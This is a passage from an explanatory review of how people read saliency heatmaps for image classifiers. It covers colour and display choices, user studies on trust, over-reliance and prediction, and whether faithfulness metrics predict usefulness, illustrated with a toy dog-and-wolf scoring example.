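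Jacovi and colleagues also examined the effect of neighbouring words. When two words formed a phrase, such as "New York", a darker shade on the first word made a moderately shaded second word seem more important. When the two words did not form a phrase, a darker neighbour made the word seem less important. In a further experiment with 36 people and SHAP values, the effect within phrases came from the word on the right instead of the left. The exact pattern is therefore uncertain, and some of the effects were only just statistically significant. Both experiments still indicate that people don't read each word's shade on its own, although the map assigns each word a separate number.

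These studies show that the biases exist but don't establish that they are large. A word's length is unlikely to make a reader confuse dark red with nearly white. The biases matter more when two features are similar in color, as the head and the grass are in map A.

### From numbers to colours

A heatmap of an image can mislead readers because of how software turns the relevances into colours. The obvious method gives the most relevant pixel full brightness and scales the rest in proportion. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, found that this hides most of the map. For their photograph of a fireboat, the heatmap looked much like one showing only the 500 most relevant pixels, which held 7.7% of the relevance. Across 63 images of about a million pixels each, roughly 150,000 pixels would have to be visible to show 80%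 of the relevance. Many of these are so much weaker than the strongest pixel that people can't distinguish them from black.

The proposed remedy is to clip the map at the top, so that the strongest 1% of pixels all appear at full brightness. In the fireboat photograph, this revealed pixels holding about 75% of the relevance. But readers can no longer compare the strongest pixels with one another.

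Other displays also cut off the bottom of the range. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) sets every value below the 80th percentile to the same lowest level and caps every value above the 99th. This makes for a cleaner picture, but it can remove what the reader most needs to see. So far, each patch of the dog photograph has had one number. Suppose instead that a pixel map spreads each patch's points evenly over its area:

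| Patch | Points | Share of the image | Brightness in proportion | Brightness after both cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 4 | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Body | 2 | 10% | 25% | 18% |
| Grass | 3 | 45% | 8% | 0% |
| Sky | 0 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The grass contributes a third of the score, but this is spread over so many pixels that each one is faint even in the proportional display. After the cuts, the grass looks exactly like the sky. The map is still correct, but the reader concludes that the network relies only on the dog. To estimate a region's contribution, readers have to multiply its brightness by its area, and few will think to do this.

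Colours also have no fixed meaning. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) showed participants heatmaps in which red marked evidence for the class and blue marked evidence against it. Sundararajan and colleagues use green for positive relevance and red for negative. A reader who has learned one convention will read the other backwards unless there is a legend.

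Designers also have to decide whether to lay the colours over the photograph. An overlay can hide details that the reader wants to check, while showing two separate pictures makes it harder to match a warm area with the same part of the photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a trade-off, especially for doctors who want to inspect the original image themselves.

### How the display changes people's judgement

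In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) measured how much such choices matter. They divided 90 people into three groups, and each group saw Grad-CAM maps in one format: ordinary heatmaps, contour lines, or masks that showed only the area above a threshold. In each of 60 trials, participants saw nine versions of the same map with different thresholds or colour ranges and selected all those that captured a given object well. The researchers deliberately chose maps that fitted the object imperfectly.

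Participants accepted an average of 3.6 of the nine versions when the map covered the object but spilled over its edges, and 2.4 when it covered too little of the object. This supports what the ratings collected by Mohseni and colleagues suggested, that people tolerate marked background more readily than an unmarked part of the animal. The evidence is not conclusive, because the number of accepted versions depends partly on how many of the nine thresholds cut the map near the object's outline.

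When maps extended beyond the object, participants accepted more versions as contours (4.2) or heatmaps (3.9) than as masks (2.6). A heatmap can show that the relevance outside the object is weak, whereas a mask shows everything above the threshold as equally important. Participants found contours somewhat more demanding than heatmaps. They accepted maps with widely scattered relevance less often, most clearly when those maps also extended beyond the object.

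The threshold that people preferred depended on the fault in the map. Maps that covered too little looked best with a low threshold, which enlarges the visible area, and maps that covered too much looked best with a higher one. A designer can therefore make a poorly fitting map look well aligned by adjusting the threshold, without changing any relevance values. Zhao and colleagues built a prototype that predicts which settings people will accept. They intend it to help designers anticipate readers' reactions and stress that it does not identify the best setting. Designers who used it to maximise acceptance would face the same problem as researchers who optimise maps for approval, because the participants judged only whether the map matched the object.

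Changing the colour scale alone seems to help little. In *See What I Mean?*, 455 online workers each judged from 16 heatmaps whether the network's answer was correct. They were right 51.4% of the time, although their average confidence was 73%. The heatmaps used three colour scales, including Cividis, which was designed for people with colour vision deficiency. The paper reports no significant difference in accuracy between the scales, but the tests it lists compare people with and without visual impairments under each scale, rather than one scale with another. Participants were also so close to guessing that a better scale may not have been able to help.

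The 78 participants with visual impairments, most of them colour-blind, were less confident than the others and reported more effort. The Cividis colour scale did not reduce this disadvantage. The gap in confidence was 0.46 with Cividis and 0.30 with an ordinary blue-white-red scale. These participants were no less accurate than the others, so the colours affected their confidence and effort more than their performance.

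### Where, but not what

When a map fits one object closely, people can easily identify the object. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants from 21 countries looked at heatmaps of pictures with at least two objects and chose the one the model was focusing on. One map that matched its object very well served as an attention check, and 98% of participants answered it correctly.

A heatmap gives each place in a photograph a single number, so it doesn't show which property of that place the network responded to. If the map marks a dog's head, the network may have responded to the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur, the colour or a collar. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two maps of the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look almost the same,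 so a reader can't tell from them why the network preferred one label to the other. Rudin adds that papers tend to show only the map for the correct label, which makes both the map and the network seem more convincing than they are.

Heatmaps for two labels may look alike for several reasons. The attribution method may hardly respond to the label, which is a flaw in the maps. The network may also use the same area in different ways for the two labels. Or the display may hide the difference. Suppose the dog network also computes a flute score of 0.04·head + 0.02·body + 0.03·grass. The photograph gets 9 points for "dog" and 0.09 for "flute", but software that stretches each map to the full range of colours will draw two identical heatmaps. On a common scale, the flute heatmap would be almost blank.

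A reader may also mistake what a heatmap explains. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between "Why husky?", "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and "Why dog?". Fur texture may separate the two breeds but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. Most heatmaps address only the first kind of question, and a reader can't tell this from the picture.

The difference can be large. Suppose the network computes a wolf score of 4·head + 1·body, which comes to 5 for the dog photograph. Subtracting this from the dog score, patch by patch, gives a map for "Why dog and not wolf?":

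(4, 2, 3, 0) − (4, 1, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 3, 0)

The head is the warmest part of map A but contributes nothing to the choice between dog and wolf. The grass accounts for 3 of the 4 points by which "dog" outscores "wolf".

### Comparing a picture with its caption

One experiment asked people which of two kinds of evidence mattered more to a network, something a heatmap ought to show. The researchers collected pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers and wrote a caption, such as "cab", into each one. They trained one network with captions that always matched the pictures and others with captions that were often or always wrong. To find out what each network relied on, they tested it on pictures without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it had relied mainly on the picture, as every network did for taxis.

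Fifty online workers then looked at heatmaps from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad for two of the networks. In each task they saw four pictures with their heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 10 how important the picture and the caption had been to the network. They identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For taxis and the network trained with correct captions, they wrongly thought that the caption mattered more. Workers were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

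The experiment does not show at which step the workers went wrong. The heatmaps may have been unfaithful, since the researchers checked only the networks. When one attribution method conveyed the right answer, the other did not, which suggests the maps were at least part of the problem. The workers may also have misread correct maps. A caption is small and has sharp edges, so its relevance may form a bright spot, while the relevance of the taxi or the lawn may be spread thinly over a large area. People would then have to add up the colours in each region to find the right answer.

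The workers already knew the two candidate concepts, which were in different places, so the result reflects more than difficulty in naming a concept. If people can fail at this comparison, they will find it harder still to identify a concept that nobody has suggested, or to separate two concepts in the same place, such as the shape of a head and its fur.

### Predicting the next answer

Alqaraawi and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help people predict what a network will do. Their 64 participants had a technical background, so they probably knew more about computers than most lay readers. The network's task was to detect cats and horses in everyday photographs. For each of 14 new photographs, participants first studied 12 similar examples. The network had been right about six of these, missed the animal in three, and reported an animal that was not there in the other three. Half of the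 participants saw heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation beside the examples. Everyone then predicted whether the network would report the animal in the new photograph, which they saw without a heatmap. They earned £0.50 for each correct prediction.

Participants' forecasts were correct 60.7% of the time with heatmaps and 55.1% without them. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one photograph out of 14. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs. Participants could not have known this proportion, but someone who always forecast that the network would report the animal would have been right 71% of the time, more often than participants were even with heatmaps.

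Participants overestimated the network's accuracy, expecting it to be right in 67% of cases when it was right in 43%. Across all groups, they predicted 79% of its correct answers, but only 47% of its false alarms and 37% of its misses. The study was not designed to compare these three types of case, so the exact figures are less reliable than the overall result. Studies of over-reliance directly test the separate question of whether heatmaps lead people to accept wrong answers.

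The heatmaps had a much stronger effect on what people noticed. Participants also named features they thought the network was sensitive to. With heatmaps, 84% of these were features that a heatmap can mark, such as ears, legs or a saddle, compared with 55% without heatmaps. People who saw no heatmaps more often mentioned the background, the colours or the quality of the photograph. The heatmaps therefore directed people's attention, but it is unclear whether they directed it to the right features, because the researchers did not establish which features the network used.

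Alqaraawi and colleagues offer several reasons why noticing a feature did not help much with forecasting. A horse's legs look different in the next photograph, so the reader has to guess whether the network will still respond to them. The heatmap also doesn't show how much the score would fall if the legs were missing, or whether they matter only together with something else. General properties such as contrast or lighting, which don't belong to any particular pixels, may also influence the network, and heatmaps may even draw attention away from them. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of studies with heatmaps, similarly found that the maps helped people understand which features the network used, but not how these affected its predictions.

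A heatmap that contains no information about the network can make people worse at predicting its decisions. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which one group learned about a classifier with explanations, a second without any, and a third with maps that marked the visually striking parts of the picture. The third group became worse at predicting the classifier's decisions. The comparison shows that an explanation does not help merely by making people look more carefully.

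### What follows from relevance on a dog's head

Suppose a reader sees map A displayed without any distortion, and that the head is its warmest part. Suppose also that the network reports a dog whenever the dog score is at least 5. The reader might draw any of these conclusions:

| Conclusion | Does it follow? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The head added more to the dog score than the grass did. | Yes | It added 4 points, and the grass added 3. |
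| Removing the head would lower the score by 4. | Yes, for this network | The patches add up, and an absent patch counts as 0. |
| The network recognised ears, eyes and a snout. | No | It may have responded to fur or a collar. |
| The network needs the head to report a dog. | No | The body and the grass give 5 points. |
| The network will report any dog whose head is visible. | No | The head alone gives 4 points. |
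| The head is why the network answered "dog" and not "wolf". | No | The head adds 4 points to both scores. |
| The network relies on the animal and not on its surroundings. | No | The grass supplied a third of the score. |
| The answer is correct. | No | A similar animal on a lawn could produce the same map. |

The two valid conclusions hold only if the map is faithful, and the second would not hold in a network where the patches interact. A careful reader of map A could reject the conclusion about the surroundings by looking at the grass. Checking the other conclusions requires more information, such as the map for "wolf", the network's threshold or its outputs for altered photographs. For instance, one could change the fur's texture but keep the shape of the head to find out whether the fur or the ears mattered.

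### Errors of the map, the display and the format

A heatmap can confuse readers because of the network or the attribution method, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the display may also distort the map's numbers. One can often tell these causes apart by asking whether the reader would still make the mistake with the true map, and whether they would still make it if the display were also perfect.

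A better map would keep a reader of map B from concluding that the grass doesn't matter. If the maps for "husky" and "flute" look alike only because the attribution method ignores the label, a better map would help there too. It may also prevent some of the wrong answers about taxis and captions.

A better display could make faint relevance visible, put two maps on a common scale, explain the colours and state which question the map answers. It could also give a total for each region, because a large lawn can look unimportant when its relevance is spread thinly. For text, Schuff and colleagues found that bar charts removed the influence of word length but left most of the other biases. They suspect that biases from people's own beliefs vary so much that a correction would have to adapt to each reader.

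Improving a display can also introduce new errors. Sundararajan and colleagues fill small holes in the marked areas and delete isolated specks to give the areas a clearer shape. But they acknowledge that a network may rely on a fine texture that looks like noise, in which case the cleaned picture would be less faithful to the network. They also warn that emphasising what people already consider important would encourage them to see only what they expect.

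Other errors come from the heatmap format itself. Even with accurate numbers and good colours, a single heatmap marks only locations, so it cannot separate the shape of a head from its fur, show the effect of lighting across the whole photograph, or reveal that two features matter only together. It also shows missing evidence poorly. In the experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues, the heatmap usually marked very little when the network overlooked a cat. Even if a person can point to where an ear should be, the heatmap does not show what the network would have needed to see there.

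## Whether the measures predict how well people judge the network

A map is useful if people do better at some task when they see it. Measuring this takes a task with right and wrong answers, and a comparison group that does the task without the map. In 2022, Colin, Fel and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, defined usefulness as a ratio:

usefulness = accuracy with the maps / accuracy without them

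A value of 1 means that the maps made no difference, and a value below 1 means that people did worse with them.

### Tasks that measure usefulness

Researchers use four kinds of task. The table applies them to the dog network, assuming that it reports a dog whenever the score is at least 5:

| Task | Question for the reader | What the true map A adds over the false map B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the network's output | Will the network report a dog on a lawn if a bush hides the head? | A gives the right answer (2 + 3 = 5, so yes). B gives the wrong one (3 + 1 = 4, so no). |
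| Spotting wrong decisions | Is the answer "dog" right for this photograph? | Nothing. Both maps mark the dog, and the answer is right. |
| Detecting a bias | Does the network rely on anything besides the animal? | A shows the grass, and B hides it. |
| Classifying with the network's help | Which breed of dog is this? | Very little. Neither map says what to look for on the head. |

The true map clearly helps with only two of these questions. An experiment using one of the others could correctly show that a faithful map is no more useful than a false one.

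### Why trust ratings are not enough

Trust ratings are quicker to collect than performance data, and researchers still use them as evidence. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated 60 maps each. One statement they rated was "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification."

If a heatmap persuades a participant to trust a wrong answer, the average rating rises and the average performance falls. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which a program made bail decisions using forbidden features such as race or gender, but the explanations named acceptable features, such as earlier time in jail. The 41 participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust the program with these misleading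 explanations than without any, although its decisions were the same.

Trust ratings can also miss differences in usefulness. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three attribution methods and found no significant difference in trust or satisfaction, but people performed better with one method than with the others.

### What 68 user studies found

*How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review by Romy Müller, covers 68 studies of how heatmaps affect people's performance with images. Of these, 47 compared heatmaps with no heatmaps:

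| Effect of the heatmaps | Studies reporting it | Share of the 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Some benefit | 26 | 55% |
| Some cost | 14 | 30% |
| Some null effect | 33 | 70% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one study can report several effects, such as a benefit for some images and harm for others. They also don't show how large the effects were. Only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis. About half of the publications presented a new technique and added a user study to it, which may have favoured positive results.

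Whether heatmaps helped depended most on the task. They often helped with tasks about the network, such as predicting its output or finding its faults. For tasks about the image, such as naming an object or a disease, Müller found no convincing evidence that heatmaps helped with ordinary classification, whether the images were easy or hard. Teaching was the exception, as people who studied heatmaps while learning to tell similar species apart did better afterwards, when the heatmaps were no longer shown.

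Bias detection is the best-supported use of heatmaps. Participants who saw heatmaps were more likely to report that a network relied on an irrelevant cue, and less likely to recommend a biased network for sale. Interviews with professional developers gave similar results. But participants who saw the heatmaps did not completely reject the biased networks. The heatmaps helped participants detect networks that relied on a misleading cue, but not networks with mislabelled training data or partly reset weights. For those networks, participants tended to ignore the heatmaps and look at the predicted labels.

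Müller attributes this pattern to heatmaps showing only locations. A heatmap therefore helps when the location alone reveals the fault, as when it highlights the snow in a picture of a husky, but not when a network confuses two species of fox.

The review also casts doubt on whether better maps lead to better performance. In several experiments, distorting the maps or making them highlight irrelevant areas had little effect. People estimated ages from photographs of faces equally well with normal and distorted maps. In one study, well-placed maps did harm because people then agreed with the network whether or not it was right.

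### How maps lead people to accept wrong answers

Several studies in the review found that heatmaps made people agree with the network more often without making them more accurate. In one study, heatmaps led doctors to diagnose disease in images of healthy patients. In another, people shown heatmaps agreed more often with the network's low-confidence predictions and less often with its high-confidence predictions.

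Kim, Meister and colleagues, in *HIVE* (2022), measured this kind of over-reliance in 19 small studies with 50 online workers each. In one task, workers saw a photograph with one predicted class and its explanation, and said whether they thought the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the class they thought was correct. They also chose the class they thought the network had predicted. The researchers left out the names of the classes so that workers had to use the explanations. The results for Grad-CAM were:

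| Photographs | Believed the prediction | Found the correct class among four | Found the network's answer among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, network right | 72% | 71% | 69% |
| Birds, network wrong | 67% | 26% | 54% |
| Everyday objects, network right | 71% | 51% | 48% |
| Everyday objects, network wrong | 55% | 30% | 36% |

Workers believed wrong predictions about birds almost as often as right ones. The second row also shows why a faithful map may not prevent this. When the network misclassified a bird, workers identified the network's answer about twice as often as they would have by guessing, but they did no better than chance at identifying the correct class. The maps therefore contained some information about the network's decision, but workers could not use it to tell that the decision was wrong.

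The workers still valued explanations. They would choose a network without explanations only if it was more accurate than one with them, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk uses.

A map can also make people too suspicious. Labarta and colleagues showed 139 people a photograph, its correct label and one explanation, and asked whether the network had classified the photograph correctly. The participants did not see the network's answer, which was right half the time, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

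| Explanation | Judged "right" when the network was right | Judged "right" when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 75.2% | 35.6% | 69.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 78.4% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 74.8% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| SHAP | 33.5% | 21.9% | 55.8% |
| LIME | 59.0% | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.1% | 49.6% | 53.2% |

The confidence scores, shown for the network's three highest-ranked answers, worked better than any heatmap. Grad-CAM and SHAP differed far more in how suspicious they made people than in how well people told right answers from wrong ones. People who saw SHAP maps called the network's answer wrong about 72% of the time, against about 32% with Grad-CAM. Labarta and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM helped people most to trust the network and SHAP helped them most to question it, but someone who called every answer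 wrong would catch every error without learning anything from the map.

Measuring only how often people accept right predictions, or only how often they reject wrong ones, can therefore reverse the ranking of two methods, so an experiment needs to measure both.

### Concentration compared with people's decisions

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) was among the first studies to compare measures of heatmaps with people's performance on ordinary photographs. Its 320 lay participants saw a photograph, the network's answer and its confidence, and decided whether the answer was right. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for a small region that keeps the class score high. Others also saw a map of the most striking object, computed without the network, or the three most similar training images of the predicted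 class.

A third of the photographs were ones the network had classified correctly, a third were ordinary errors, and a third were adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to make the network fail. The average accuracies were:

| Shown beside the answer and confidence | Everyday photographs | Breeds of dog |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
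| Map of the striking object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The heatmaps made little difference on everyday photographs, and extremal perturbation made people significantly worse at judging breeds. Heatmaps looked better when Nguyen and colleagues weighted the results for unaltered everyday photographs by how often each kind of case occurs in practice. Accuracy was then up to 88.8% with heatmaps and 84.8% with confidence scores alone. Some of this gain may come from people with explanations generally accepting more of the network's answers, most of which are right in practice.

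For the correctly classified photographs, the researchers then compared people's accuracy with three measures of concentration: the pointing game and two measures of how much the highlighted area overlaps with a box around the object. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on photographs of dogs and for extremal perturbation on both collections. People often made the right decision even when the heatmap missed the object.

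Kim and colleagues came to the same conclusion a year later. They found that how much a Grad-CAM heatmap concentrated on the object was almost uncorrelated with people's confidence in a prediction, and had no meaningful relationship with which of four classes they chose.

Both studies tested only concentration, so their results are not evidence about faithfulness. A faithful map has low concentration whenever the network relies on the background.

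### Faithfulness compared with people's predictions

In 2019, Biessmann and Refiano compared attribution methods by asking people to classify images from the parts that each method selected. According to Müller's review, the results differed from automatic measures of how well the methods matched the network. Methods whose maps were easier to use also seemed more likely to lead people to repeat the network's errors. The experiment tested whether people could recognise an object from a map, which is quite different from testing whether they understood the network.

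Colin and colleagues tested understanding more directly. They recruited 1,150 online workers, of whom about 720 passed their checks. Each worker studied five photographs with the network's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps from one method. The worker then predicted the network's answers for seven new photographs without heatmaps, which required learning a rule that applied to new images. Each worker repeated this procedure twice with new examples. As a control, one group saw maps that marked visually striking areas regardless of what the network used.

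There were three separate experiments. In the first, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, and half of its answers were wrong, so knowing the animals did not help. In another, a network classified leaves from two plant families that most people cannot tell apart. In the last, a network often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the usefulness of each method, averaged over the three rounds:

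| Maps | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Striking areas only | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

For huskies and wolves, workers predicted the network's answers significantly better with Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad maps than with no maps. By the last round, workers who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of the answers, compared with 63% for those without maps. Gradient maps, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with the leaves, but no method helped with the foxes.

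The researchers measured faithfulness by deletion, subtracting the score from 1 so that a higher value means a more faithful explanation. Faithfulness did not predict usefulness, and the two may even have been negatively related. Some of the least useful methods for the huskies and the leaves were among the most faithful by this measure. Faithfulness also did not explain why the maps failed on the foxes.

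Colin and colleagues then looked for other explanations. Simpler maps, measured by how well a standard image format could compress them, were more useful for the huskies, but not clearly for the leaves. The strongest predictor was how similar the marked regions of the two classes looked. People can learn the rule when a map marks snow for one class and grass for the other, but not when it marks nearly identical fox faces for both, however faithful the map is.

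Across the six methods in the table, usefulness for the huskies has a correlation of only 0.18 with usefulness for the leaves. If usefulness on one task hardly predicts usefulness on another, no single ranking of the methods can predict both.

### Trust, performance and seven measures in one experiment

Kares and colleagues extended the earlier work by comparing trust, performance and a wider range of measures for the same maps. The 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology, so they probably understood the maps better than most lay readers. Each participant saw maps from one method for 12 classes of everyday photographs. For each class, they studied three photographs with their maps, estimated what percentage of that class the network classifies correctly, and predicted which of six new photographs it would get right.

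| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error of the accuracy estimate | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions for new photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion (high is good) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Deletion (low is good) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
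| Monotonicity (high is good) | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Average sensitivity (low is good) | 0.91 | 1.67 | 0.90 |
| Entropy (low is compact) | 10.5 | 9.3 | 10.1 |
| Sparseness | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Share of relevance in the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

People estimated accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM than with the other two methods, and predicted new photographs better with Grad-CAM than with LIME. But guided backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven measures. It was also the method that failed the randomisation test, so its good values are not strong evidence that it explained what the network had learned.

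Kares and colleagues treat low sparseness as a sign of a compact map, which would make Grad-CAM the most compact. This appears to be a mistake, because they computed sparseness with Quantus, which uses a Gini index, so a high value means a compact map. The entropy scores confirm this, since they rank the three methods in the order expected if high sparseness means compactness. Guided backpropagation would then be best on five measures, which makes the mismatch between the measures and people's performance slightly larger.

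Kares and colleagues also tested whether people estimated a class's accuracy better when its maps scored better on the measures. Lower deletion was associated with better estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, and higher concentration was associated with better estimates for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. With guided backpropagation, an increase of 0.1 in concentration was associated with an error about 1.8 points smaller. Other results were the opposite of what the measures should predict. For example, people who saw Grad-CAM or LIME maps made better estimates for classes with less stable maps. Some of the results that Kares and colleagues call counterintuitive concern sparseness, and these make sense once the scale is reversed.

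These associations are tentative because each measure had only 12 values per method, one for each class. The analysis accounted for differences between participants but not for some classes being harder to estimate than others. A measure could therefore appear significant only because its values happened to be better for the easier classes.

The experiment confirms the earlier finding that the method with the best measured values isn't always the most useful. It qualifies the finding that measures have no relationship with performance, since deletion and concentration showed some relationship with it. The experiment had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the methods helped. Grad-CAM may also have benefited from how its maps were displayed. Its colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, while the photograph behind LIME's maps was faint and guided backpropagation's maps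 had none behind them. However, all participants could see the original picture above the map.

### A similar result for counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different prediction, such as "if this mushroom had no smell, the model would call it edible". *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, March 2026) compared seven measures of such explanations with ratings from 167 people. The measures included the number of features changed and the distance from the original case. The participants rated 85 explanations for data on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease.

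Only one measure correlated significantly with overall rated quality across all the explanations (0.31), and the other six correlations were below 0.1 in size. These overall figures combine opposite patterns. Several measures correlated negatively with ratings for mushrooms, down to −0.64, and several correlated positively for obesity, up to 0.52. None correlated significantly for heart disease. Combining measures improved predictions of the ratings only a little. In the example the researchers show in detail, predictions became worse with more than about four measures.

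The study doesn't test whether heatmap measures predict usefulness. Measures such as the number of changed features have no direct equivalent for heatmaps, and the participants rated explanations instead of using them for a task. The study also had only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, so it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. A warning about pooling datasets does carry over to heatmaps. A correlation near zero across several datasets can mean that a measure is unrelated to people's judgements, or that the relationship is positive in some datasets and negative in others.

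### Whether low correlations make the measures useless

Readers mostly do no better with maps that score well on these measures. The measures may be useless because they don't capture anything that matters to readers, but a low correlation can also have several other causes.

The studies compared too few methods to estimate correlations precisely. With the six methods that Colin and colleagues tested, a correlation within one task has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. An observed correlation of zero would be compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.81 to 0.81. With the three methods that Kares and colleagues tested, a correlation between methods would have to exceed 0.99 to be significant.

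Noise also lowers correlations. If reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not due to chance, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the measure × reliability of the performance score)

Nguyen and colleagues compared individual photographs, which gave them many more data points. But the 161 participants who judged everyday photographs answered only 30 questions each, spread over 450 photographs and five conditions, or about two answers per photograph in each condition. If people's true accuracy averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 20 points between photographs, two answers per photograph would give a reliability of 0.4, and even a perfect measure would show a correlation of only 0.63. If the measure also had a reliability of 0.4, the correlation could not exceed 0.4. On these assumptions, the true relationship would still be modest, but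 stronger than the observed correlation of 0.22.

The measures are also noisy. The results of removal tests depend on the filling and the size of the removed parts, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) adds that they also depend on whether one tracks the network's confidence in its own answer or in the correct one. Colin and colleagues used only deletion, so their result may not hold for other tests of faithfulness.

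Some of the tasks could hardly have shown a benefit from better maps, because most people can check whether a photograph shows a common object without any map. Nguyen and colleagues also calculated their correlations only for cases where the network's answer was right, so a participant who accepted every answer would have had perfect accuracy regardless of the maps. The clearest sign of this problem is that people did about as well with the map of the striking object, which contained no information about the network, as with Grad-CAM. That experiment could not show whether faithfulness matters, because people could do the task without knowing how the network worked.

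### Necessary but not sufficient

Defenders of faithfulness measures can also reply that faithfulness is necessary for usefulness but not sufficient. A reader has to understand the map as well. Suppose, as a rough model, that usefulness is faithfulness multiplied by readability, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Hypothetical map | Faithfulness | Readability | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
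| Regions | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Heavily smoothed | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

The correlation between faithfulness and usefulness across these maps is −0.84. Yet any of them would be more useful if it were more faithful and no harder to read. So even if Colin and colleagues found a negative correlation, faithfulness could still be essential.

This reply could be used to explain away any result unless it also implies a prediction. It implies that, on tasks about the network, people should do worse when a map becomes less faithful but looks just as clear. The experiments offer some support. For huskies and wolves, the maps of striking areas had a usefulness of 0.95, while every map computed from the network was above 1. Müller also cites an experiment on visual quality control in which people looking for defects did worse with misplaced highlights than with none. Those highlights were simulated,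 and the task was about the image, so this shows only that highlighting the wrong places does harm when people need to know where to look.

Faithfulness doesn't seem to be necessary when a person only has to accept or reject an answer. A person can correctly accept "dog" with the help of map B. But faithfulness is necessary for learning what the network relies on, because map B would lead the same person to wrongly expect the network to ignore the grass.

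No experiment described here varied faithfulness in small steps while keeping the display the same, so nobody knows how much more useful a map becomes when its AOPC or deletion score improves by a given amount. Developers can use these measures to reject maps that misrepresent the network. But a developer who claims that a new method helps people because it has a better deletion score still has to test it with people, on the task they will use it for.

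## Quality scores and simpler summaries shown to the reader

Developers use quality measures to choose between heatmaps, but a designer could also show the score to the reader, for instance as "explanation quality: 85%" beside the heatmap. Whether this helps depends on what the score measures and how the reader interprets it. Designers can also withhold poor explanations, let readers ask questions about the heatmap, or replace it with a summary.

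### Three numbers that look alike

A screen could show three different percentages for the photograph of the dog. The network's confidence is how strongly its output favours "dog" over the other answers. The heatmap's quality score is how well the map does on some property, such as faithfulness. The chance that the decision is right is the share of correct answers among similar cases, found by testing the network on labelled photographs. Confidence equals this chance only if the network is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

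Suppose the network now sees a wolf on a lawn, and the wolf's head and body count as present just as a dog's would. The score is again 9, and the network wrongly answers "dog". Suppose also that 90% of all photographs with a score of 9 do show dogs:

| Photograph | Map shown | Infidelity of the map (low is good) | Chance that "dog" is right, given a score of 9 | The answer "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
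| Dog on a lawn | A | 0 | 90% | right |
| Dog on a lawn | B | 3 | 90% | right |
| Wolf on a lawn | A | 0 | 90% | wrong |
| Wolf on a lawn | B | 3 | 90% | wrong |

Map A explains the wrong answer as accurately as the right one. A reader who takes the quality score as a sign of whether the answer is correct will accept the wolf as a dog because map A's score is perfect, and will reject a real dog because map B's score is poor.

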